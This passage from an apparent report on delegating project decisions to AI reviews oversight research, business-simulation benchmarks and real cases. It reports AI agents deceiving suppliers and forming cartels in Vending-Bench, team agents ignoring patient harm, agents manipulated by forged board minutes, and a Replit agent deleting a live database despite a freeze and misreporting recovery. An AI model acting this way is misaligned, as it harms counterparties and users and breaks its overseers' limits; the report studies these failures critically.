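*Flow-by-Flow* describes the limit but does not measure how detection rises with effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this for AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts using a tool that showed one line of a company's financial statement per lookup. It caught none of the errors the researchers had planted with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped most because the reviewer chose well, finding the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would have.

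When the reviewer could choose how much to check, however, it nearly always checked either nothing or everything. When 5% of drafts were faulty, a single lookup would have beaten either extreme by about four minutes per draft. The reviewer checked more, on average, when the researchers told it that more drafts were faulty.

People get tired and bored, so the comparison with software reviewers is uncertain. Still, a person who signs some approvals unread and studies others for an hour is making a similar choice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, some users of AI agents skip checking altogether to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session.

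Adding a second AI system as reviewer did not save money or time either. In 20 cases, *Counting the Bandages* compared a stronger model working alone with a cheaper model whose drafts went to a reviewer. Neither setup let an error through, but the pair cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Twenty cases are too few to show how either setup would handle rare errors.

Better screens might let reviewers catch more problems in the same time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a good way to test this. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, using one of four screens. Two of the screens showed exactly the same facts about what the agent had already done. One listed them in chronological order, and the other linked them to show what the actions added up to, so any difference between those two groups would come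 from the layout. The hospital has the same problem of seeing what separate actions add up to when the £60,000 change is split into seven requests.

A test of reviewers also has to include requests that they should approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave participants 18 actions by an AI assistant, of which seven went beyond what the user wanted and 11 were necessary for the task. If the test had counted only the stopped actions, a participant who refused everything would have received a perfect score, even though the assistant would have been useless.

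### When a human signature protects a bad system

Ineffective review would be merely wasteful if nobody relied on it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments do rely on it. He collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions, and compared what they require with research on how people use algorithms. His argument runs as follows:

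1. The policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees each decision.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what this oversight requires.
3. So the condition lets governments use flawed algorithms without fixing them, and creates a false sense of security.
4. When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can blame the person who was supposed to be overseeing it.

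The last step writes into policy what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for the failures of an automated system they had little control over. Legal tests of meaningful involvement try to rule out approvals that people sign without real review.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad if it covers every task. When people were better than the AI, as in the bird task, letting them make the final decision produced the best results. But governments seldom check whether people are better than the AI before they require oversight, which supports the rest of Green's argument. A hospital committee could make the same mistake, because once it hears that the project manager approves everything, it may stop asking whether the agent is any good.

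Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until the justification is approved. For the hospital's small changes, the steering committee could do the reviewing, with someone from the clinics present. A committee can rubber-stamp as easily as a manager can, but it would have one report to read instead of 400 requests.

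### A manager with 400 requests

Reviewing all 400 requests at 40 minutes each would take the project manager seven weeks a year. If the agent instead refers 60 doubtful requests to her and she checks a quarter of the other 340, she will have 145 reviews to do, which would take about two and a half weeks. If the steering committee can spare her for only one week, she can review 56 requests, fewer than the 60 referrals. The committee should then give the agent fewer kinds of request or find a second reviewer. If it does neither, the patent examiners' experience suggests that she will finish on time by approving more requests and examining them less carefully.

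For the requests she does review, the screen should hide the agent's recommendation until she has entered her own answer. The evidence that this helps is indirect, but it takes little extra effort when she is reading the request anyway. It also lets the hospital record how often she and the agent disagree and, once someone has looked into the disagreements, who tends to be right on which kinds of request. The agent should then send her more of the kinds she usually gets right. If the agent is usually right about a kind of request, requiring her approval probably makes those decisions worse.

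The hospital can measure how many flawed requests the reviewer catches by planting some among the real ones and stopping them before they reach the supplier. If she catches ten out of twenty, the hospital can be fairly confident that her true rate is well above one in five, because a reviewer with that rate would catch ten or more only about once in 400 such tests. She should know that the tests exist, though this may make her more alert than usual, so the result may somewhat overstate her normal catch rate. The planted set should also include sound requests with odd wording, to measure how many good ones she turns down.

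If she catches fewer than a third, the break-even rate calculated earlier, the hospital should end her routine checks and have someone with more time review the sample used to track the agent's error rate. The hours this frees should go to referred requests and ward appeals. People would still handle all prescribing changes, but these need the same test, since a pharmacist who signs 30 in an afternoon can also miss a wrong dose.

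## Tests of AI systems as project decision-makers

The hospital needs to know what mistakes the AI agent makes, as well as how many a reviewer catches. A delegate can fail by deciding badly, or by deciding skilfully in pursuit of something the organisation doesn't want. Tests of AI systems as decision-makers therefore have to cover both competence and fidelity to the organisation's aims. Competence is easier to test because a researcher can usually find something to count.

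### Managers and AI systems facing the same decisions

Kögel, Meile and Canos Daros (2025), in *Who's Steering Whom, and in which Direction?*, compared how 37 top managers and generative AI responded to project decision cases. Using phenomenological analysis, a qualitative approach that looks at how respondents make sense of a situation, they found systematic differences on important dimensions. They think these differences could steer projects in different directions as people and AI come to share the decisions, and they warn against carelessly delegating big decisions to AI.

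The comparison cannot show which answers would have produced better projects, so a difference from the managers is not in itself an error. The differences still matter because they were systematic. When ten project managers in a hospital group make their own decisions, some of their habits offset each other. This no longer happens if they all follow the same AI system, because its tendencies affect every project.

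Heise's *AI as boss* describes an older experiment, from 2024, that did measure results. Students, bank managers and GPT-4o each ran a simulated car company. GPT-4o beat the top two students and top two managers on almost every measure. However, the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner than any of the students, because it had pursued short-term growth and could not adapt to a sudden slump. The bank managers made the same mistake and were also dismissed sooner than the students. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the game shows that a decision-maker can lead on most measures and still be dismissed early.

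*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tested five newer models on moving resources between parts of a company while four advisers with different roles gave conflicting advice. The models nearly always produced valid plans that respected the constraints, but they differed in how well the size and direction of the change suited the situation. Models that engaged more deeply with the conflicting advice tended to propose more moderate, hedged changes. Sticking to the existing course helped when the situation was ambiguous but hurt when a reversal was needed.

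Both tendencies would be awkward at a stage gate, where the right decision may be to stop the project. Suppose the hospital's finance team wants to end the records project and the clinics want it fully funded. Continuing with 20% less money might look like a fair compromise but leave the hospital with a system nobody can use.

### Choosing experiments on a budget

Anyone running a research project has to decide what to try next with limited money, and researchers can measure how well people or AI systems do this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models on eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The tested model described an experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same one in every test, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. The tested model then chose the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40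 hours of computing on a single chip, within five days.

Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems under the same limits, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. If the best attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needed 10, the model scored 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including the expert's pay. The best models' scores on this measure have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

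The transcripts also showed a weakness in Claude Fable 5.1's judgement, as it rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just random variation. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. A project manager makes the same mistake as the model when she treats one good month as proof that a supplier has improved.

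Most projects also lack the clear score that these problems had. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn ran a version that hid the scoring method from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, either drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse too. But this version is closer to the hospital's situation, since nobody can give the AI agent a formula for whether a new report is worth £4,000 to a clinic.

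The results on fidelity were encouraging. An AI auditor looked for results that a model had obtained by breaking the rules, and people checked whatever it flagged. It flagged none of the official results from the four leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit their prompts and task design, which discouraged cheating and left few ways to do it. An organisation that gives an AI agent looser instructions and wider access can't assume it will get the same result.

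TasteVal gives the model a problem to solve, whereas a steering committee must first decide which problems to fund. Anthropic tested something closer to that decision with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals in which the correct answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with those answers about 77% of the time. *Taste: can AI models judge AI safety research proposals*, a discussion of the benchmark by one of its creators, reports that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the choice. Because the test measures agreement with experts, a model would lose marks for recognizing a good proposal that the experts had missed.

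AI companies themselves seem to leave these decisions to people. *rTaste* (2026) reports that a risk assessment of four leading AI laboratories found no sign that they let AI agents decide what to research or how to spend the budget.

### A year running a vending machine

Simulated businesses test how well an AI system makes a long series of connected decisions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end.

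Scores have risen quickly. Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. That is still about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The estimate is not based on a person playing.

The table lists the scores and conduct of four other models. The details come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for Opus 5's conduct, from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

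| Model | Average final balance | What it did to get there |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids, broke agreements with other AI agents and ignored complaints that called for refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

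The agents had instructions to make as much money as possible, so lying to a supplier served that goal. A hospital that told a purchasing agent to get the lowest price would want it to do so honestly, and would have to answer for any lies if a supplier sued. Lying also did not reliably increase earnings in this test, since Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and earned less than Opus 5.

Conduct has not steadily improved with each release. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the model behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 had returned to the deceptive negotiating that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A hospital should repeat its own tests of conduct before upgrading, even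 with the same vendor, because the new version may treat the hospital's suppliers differently.

*CEO-Bench* (2026) simulates a software company, which an AI agent runs for 500 days, starting with $1m and no customers. The score is again the cash at the end. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a difficulty for all these tests, since simplifying a market makes decisions easier to score but removes much of what makes them hard. Real markets may be much harder. When Andon Labs let AI agents run 15 real businesses for 77 hours, all 15 lost money (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026).

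### Schedules and change requests

Scheduling tests come closer to a project manager's daily work. In *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026), a simulator lists the activities that could start immediately, based on which earlier activities have finished and which people and machines are free. The AI model picks one, and the simulator advances the project and draws up a new list. *DynaSchedBench* (2026) also removes invalid actions before the model chooses.

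These tests measure how well a model ranks options that other software has already checked. They cannot show whether the model would respect a limit, because it has no chance to break one. Checking options in advance would be a good way to build the hospital's own system, with an ordering screen that never offers the AI agent a £14,000 purchase.

Change control has had much less attention. *Toward Agentic Software Project Management* (Assalaarachchi, Masood and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found software management among the least studied uses of language models in software engineering. The paper proposes an AI "junior project manager" with four working modes, which give it more or less independence depending on a task's complexity and risk, but doesn't test it.

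The hospital would therefore do best to write its own test from last year's requests. Two experienced managers should first decide the same sample separately. If they agree on only 85% of requests, an AI agent that agrees with either of them 85% of the time is doing about as well as that comparison can show. The criteria also need rewriting for the requests they disagree on.

### Teams of AI agents

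Many organisations will give a project to several AI agents instead of one. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team behaves as well as one agent running on the same model. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

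The software could not meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27. Treating only those 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445. Every agent or team had to choose which goal to miss and by how much.

In each team, a project-manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's gap on one task therefore did not predict its gap on the other.

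To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read the agents' transcripts. Teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice harm to patients, and to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to about four points. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

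Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility and compare it with bystanders failing to help in an emergency and with the decisions behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. A project with separate managers for each package of work can fail in the same way if each manager delivers what they promised but nobody checks whether the parts are safe together. The table compares the remedies the researchers tried on the sepsis task with their human equivalents.

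| Change to the AI team | Effect on the sepsis task | Equivalent in a human project |
|---|---|---|
| A shared group chat | Partial improvement with two of the models | A weekly coordination call |
| Review of each module before acceptance, even with safety as the focus | Did not close the gap | Sign-off for each package of work |
| Telling every coding agent that it is responsible for safety | Did not close the gap | "Safety is everyone's job" |
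| One safety lead who may change any module | Helped most models, unevenly | A named safety lead with power over every package |
| A safety lead and a written safety specification | Closed the gap reliably | The same lead, working from requirements agreed at the start |

Extra review failed here too, as it often does with people. Giving one agent the duty to look at the whole system and the power to change it worked. The specification alone helped a little, apparently by making the coding agents more cautious, since they did not test the software more often.

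This is a problem for the advice to keep AI agents within strict limits. Developers train agents to stick to their assigned task, and one that strays from it can do damage. But an agent that respects its limits may also ignore a danger just beyond them. The hospital should keep the limits on the agent that approves changes and make someone else responsible for how the approved changes work together. For prescribing screens, that should be a pharmacist with the power to stop a release.

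The researchers treat the single agent's more cautious choice as the right one, which is easy to accept when a missed case means a death. But a team that misses more cases to save money is still pursuing one of the goals it was given. If a steering committee sets two conflicting goals, the way the AI agents are arranged can determine which one takes priority. The committee should set that priority itself and write it down. All the models in the study were versions of Claude, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

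### Values that come with the model

A hospital can organise its own AI agents, but it usually can't retrain the model they run on. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) studied how much a vendor's training limits the recommendations a manager can get. A behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce after alignment, the training that fits a model to values such as safety and honesty.

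Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, tests at a food company show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Park asked each model for a recommendation 50 times with no further context, then 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the cautious option without pressure chose the other option more than half the time under pressure.

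| Model | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

The totals differ because Park counted only dilemmas where the model initially favoured the cautious option. The two versions of Llama have the same design, so the difference between them is good evidence that the later training caused the rigidity.

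Park also gives a way to estimate in advance how hard a recommendation will be to reverse. If a model picks the cautious option with probability p without pressure, its distance from even odds is −ln(2√(p(1 − p))). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The distance is 0.51 at p = 0.9 and 1.61 at p = 0.99. In the aligned version of Llama, pressure reversed two of the four recommendations with the shortest distances and none of the nine with the longest.

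Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve this problem, but the experiment doesn't show that. A looming bankruptcy doesn't make contaminated food safer, so a model that held to its recommendation may have shown good judgement. The prompts also applied pressure without giving the model a rule. Nobody told it that the board had considered the risk and decided to continue production below a certain level. An AI agent with written criteria like the hospital's might follow them even when its own first recommendation would differ, and the hospital can test that directly. The two commercial models were small and are no longer current.

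The finding matters more when a manager wants advice on an open question, such as whether to delay the launch for two more weeks of testing. If the model recommends delay 50 times out of 50 whatever the circumstances, its advice reflects the vendor's general preference. If she usually accepts that advice, the vendor has some of the real authority over her project. Park suggests that organisations may even prefer to hand over their most contested decisions, because a fixed answer avoids an argument. This is speculation, but a steering committee tired of settling disputes between clinics could easily do it.

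A second experiment asked the two versions of Llama to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. After alignment, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The rankings were almost as lopsided as before, so alignment had mostly replaced one preference with another. Park advises organisations to measure such preferences before choosing a vendor and to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

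### What the tests leave out

The people in these tests are mostly simulated. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that other AI models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2. A simulated supplier that an agent has cheated cannot complain to the hospital's board or warn other bidders, and a simulated clinic manager does not get angry after waiting a year for a form.

In most tests, success is also defined in advance, usually as a sum of money or a score, whereas people in real projects often disagree about what counts as success. Srinivasan and colleagues did measure ethics when they had teams write consulting proposals, but they took the ethical standards from the published constitution of Claude, the model they were testing. This was a reasonable way to check whether the model met its developer's aims, but a hospital that used the same scores to choose a delegate would be accepting the vendor's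 values as its own.

Rare, large losses are easy to miss. If the hospital's AI agent handles 400 test requests without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or three a year. Andon Labs ran each new model six times on its own, so a disaster that occurs in one run in ten would be missed about half the time. Adding more ordinary requests would find such errors slowly, so the hospital should fill part of the test with dangerous requests, such as form changes that quietly alter a dose, and count those results separately.

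An AI system may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, in ways that are hard to predict. A model that treats a vending simulation as a game may lie more freely than it would to a real supplier, while one that suspects a safety check may behave better than usual. High scores or bad conduct in a simulation therefore can't be assumed to carry over to a live purchasing system.

The hospital can reduce this problem by running the agent on live requests for three months while the project manager decides them as before. The agent would record its decisions, but nobody would act on them. The requests would look exactly like those it will handle later, and the hospital could compare the agent's decisions with the manager's on about 100 of them. The trial would not show how the agent responds when its own approvals have consequences, such as a supplier replying that the job will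 cost twice as much. To test that, the hospital would have to let the agent approve a few real changes under a very low monthly cap.

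## Organisations that have let AI systems decide

Some organisations have gone beyond trials and given AI systems a public office, a shop to run or access to live software. They often announce more than they have actually delegated, so each case needs to be checked to establish who authorised the arrangement, what the system could do alone and who was accountable for the results.

### Albania's AI minister

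In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella (Albanian for "sun") would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". This was an attractive promise in a country that had prosecuted 30 former high officials for corruption, according to Brojka's *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (2026).

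Diella is not legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person. The president's decree approving the cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Tirana Times (2025) cites a different article, in the decree appointing Rama, but he is responsible for the system in both accounts.

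Diella's work has also fallen well short of the title. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had any real role in decisions, and an IT specialist it interviewed called Diella "just a chatbot". Albania had amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow four uses of AI:

- helping to draft requests for proposals
- supporting electronic auctions and purchasing systems
- automatically freezing and unfreezing a tender when a bidder complains
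- monitoring how suppliers carry out their contracts

None of these covers choosing the winning bid. Freezing a tender comes closest to a decision, since a supplier can lose weeks during a freeze. Brojka points out that the amendments don't specify how to monitor the systems or which institution will be liable for errors. She also understood that the government would buy a different AI system for procurement, which would leave Diella as the public face of work done by other software.

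Software cannot take a bribe, but Brojka warns that a model trained on old tenders in which officials secretly favoured certain bidders will repeat their choices and make them look legitimate. She recommends removing suspect tenders from the training data, which is difficult when nobody has detected the corruption.

Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Koha's *Shqiperia krijoi Diellen per ta luftuar korrupsionin* reported that the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026), and no court had convicted anyone at that point. Still, the case shows why it matters who can change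 an AI system's settings, because a bidder who can't bribe the software might bribe the people who maintain it.

On 17 November 2026 the Albanian government presented a new system of centralised procurement, as Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Rama* for the country's public broadcaster. AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a file on each business so that firms need not collect paperwork for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Diella's own figures, in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), are more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, which reflect service work more than ministerial decisions.

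Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for procurement. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually rather than rely on what Diella shows. This is better than the original plan because it gives a losing bidder records to challenge, not just an assurance that the software is incorruptible.

### AI systems in the boardroom

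Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns much of the country's oil, mining and railway industry. The government, its only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" that has voting rights and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008.

The legal basis for Samruk-Kazyna's AI board member is doubtful. Under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, a director "may only be a natural person", much as Delaware and English law require human directors. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, reports that the fund told an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board. He observes that this law covers who elects the directors but not who can be one.

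Voting also raises a practical problem. Directors may not delegate their functions, but somebody has to upload SKAI's papers, and somebody has to sign its ballot when the board votes by post or electronically without meeting. Ospanov thinks this help could amount to delegation. The problem could come up often, because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 without gathering in person, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*.

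SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election. The fund's attendance table does not record how anyone voted, and according to the annual report, the board uses AI to analyse data and prepare recommendations. SKAI's vote could still affect a decision, because the board had seven human members at the end of 2025 and decides by simple majority. If the people split four to three in favour of a proposal, SKAI could side with the three and tie the vote. A losing shareholder or director would then have a strong reason to ask a court whether SKAI's vote counted. Ospanov advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court overturns a decision that SKAI took part in.

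Later documents describe SKAI's position more modestly. *Board of Directors*, in Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report, lists SKAI only as a member and counts four independent directors, all of them people. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of the state railway's 2026 draft document for a Hong Kong share listing, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". Samruk-Kazyna's published list of directors still included SKAI in August 2026.

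Samruk-Kazyna plans to go further, and its *Message from the Chairman of the Management Board* sets a target for 70% of management decisions to involve AI within two years. A decision would count towards that target whether a manager read an AI summary before making it or let the system decide, so the figure is nearly useless as a measure of how much authority the fund is handing over.

International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, made its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer instead of a director. Ospanov describes it as following live discussions, picking out themes and offering analysis and recommendations. Observers normally have no vote, so the question of whether Aiden is a legal person does not arise. Aiden may still have some real authority if directors get used to waiting for its view. A steering committee that wants AI advice could copy this arrangement,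 but should hear its human members before the AI system so that they form their own opinions.

### A shop run by Claude

In Project Vend, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench 2, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month from March 2025. The AI agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Anthropic's messaging system. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and played the part of wholesalers.

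Claudius began with $1,000, and the shop's net worth fell below $800. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how it lost money:

- It turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.
- It bought tungsten cubes after one employee asked for one, then sold them for less than they had cost.
- It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were about 99% of its customers.
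- For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. The company took the loss itself and published the story, so it was never hard to tell who was responsible. A real shop would have had to refund anyone who had paid into a stranger's account.

Anthropic then changed the models, the tools and how the agents were organised, and expanded the shop to its New York and London offices. It reported in December 2025 that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared in this second phase. The table lists the main changes.

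| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Newer Claude models, with records showing what each item cost | Far fewer sales at a loss |
| A required check of prices and delivery times before every quote | Higher prices and longer waits, but promises the shop could keep |
| A separate AI agent for branded clothing and gifts | Products that sold well, often at a profit |
| An AI chief executive that set targets and ruled on requests for discounts | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |

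Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Adding an approver therefore changed the form of the generosity more than the amount. Both agents ran on Claude, so the shop had much the same problem as a hospital that checks one AI system with a copy of itself. Anthropic thought making Claudius follow a fixed procedure helped most.

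In late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* put the second design through a harder test by letting Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Reporters talked it into dropping its prices to zero, and it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered a live fish. After Seymour Cash was added to restore order, a reporter posted forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve anything. Both agents eventually accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. The machine finished more than $1,000 in debt.

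The forged minutes worked because the agents learned what they were authorised to do through the same channel that customers used. A human shop manager might also fall for a good forgery, but would probably phone a director first. The hospital's AI agent should take its limits from a record that clinics cannot write to. A change request claiming that the steering committee has raised the ceiling to £50,000 should then have no effect, however official it looks.

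In 2026 Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire, but Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay. This division is sensible because an AI agent can choose employees but cannot owe them wages. The company's 15 online businesses all lost money in 77 hours, which suggests that running a shop without human help remains difficult.

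### Who leads the work at AI companies

AI companies have begun to estimate how many of the decisions in research and software projects AI makes. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic got these percentages by having its own models rate the work.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, so the report distinguishes writing code from directing the work.

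Anthropic's 26% is not directly comparable with the 12% of changes at DeepMind that needed no steering. Anthropic's models judged who led pieces of research and development, while DeepMind counted changes to code, which may be one line or a thousand. AI raters might also give too much credit to an AI system that wrote a confident account of its own work, and having staff rate a sample would help to check this.

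Neither figure measures delegated authority. Claude might lead a piece of research that a manager had chosen and funded, and a change that needed no steering might still need a person's approval before release. Similarly, a project manager might let an AI agent plan and carry out a package of work but still decide whether to accept it.

Security analysts at eSentire, a cybersecurity company, kept AI further from their decisions. In a ten-month trial, 45 analysts in Ireland and Canada asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, and only 4% of these were requests for an explicit recommendation, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data, editing text or understanding malicious code. eSentire analysed the data with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

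The 4% counts only questions worded as requests for a recommendation. An analyst who asks what a suspicious command does, learns that it is harmless and closes the alert has let GPT-4 settle the matter without asking for one. ITPro takes the figure as a sign that analysts preferred to keep judgement with people, and it may be right. Analysts also used the tool little, averaging about 67 questions each over the ten months, and a few of them asked many of the questions. Some rarely used it again after a single error. GPT-4 is several generations old and could only answer questions in this trial, so the result is a poor guide to what analysts would hand to a current AI agent.

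### Letting an agent act without asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Alternatively, people who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions, in which case experience did not change how much they trusted it.

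Users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's 2026 account of its automatic approval mode. This could mean that 93% of the proposed actions were fine, or that people click "yes" without reading. If the hospital's project manager approved 93% of the agent's recommendations, the hospital couldn't tell from that rate alone which explanation was right. Planting flawed recommendations among the real ones would help it find out.

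Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73% of the actions these agents took through software tools involved a person in some way, and that 0.8% appeared irreversible. This suggests that most organisations have so far used AI agents for work they can undo. But Claude classified the actions from limited information, and could not always tell whether a customer's own system asked someone to approve an action later.

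With one setting, a user can give an AI agent authority to act without approval. A software developer is entitled to do that on a personal website, but a hospital's developer may not be entitled to do it while connected to the patient-records system. The hospital's scheme of delegation should therefore cover the settings of its AI tools as well as staff spending limits.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had told the agent not to make changes without permission.

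On the ninth day the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" and that he could not get the data back, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. The agent's explanation for the deletion is no more trustworthy than its advice about recovery.

Lemkin's freeze withdrew the agent's authority to change anything but left its permissions in place, so the instruction could not stop it from making changes. Diella and SKAI have the opposite problem. They have impressive titles, but there is little evidence that they can decide anything.

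Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change the code. Those changes would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Lemkin was less responsible. He could have kept a separate copy of the data, but Replit sells its service to people who do not write code, and they could reasonably expect the company to keep one for them.

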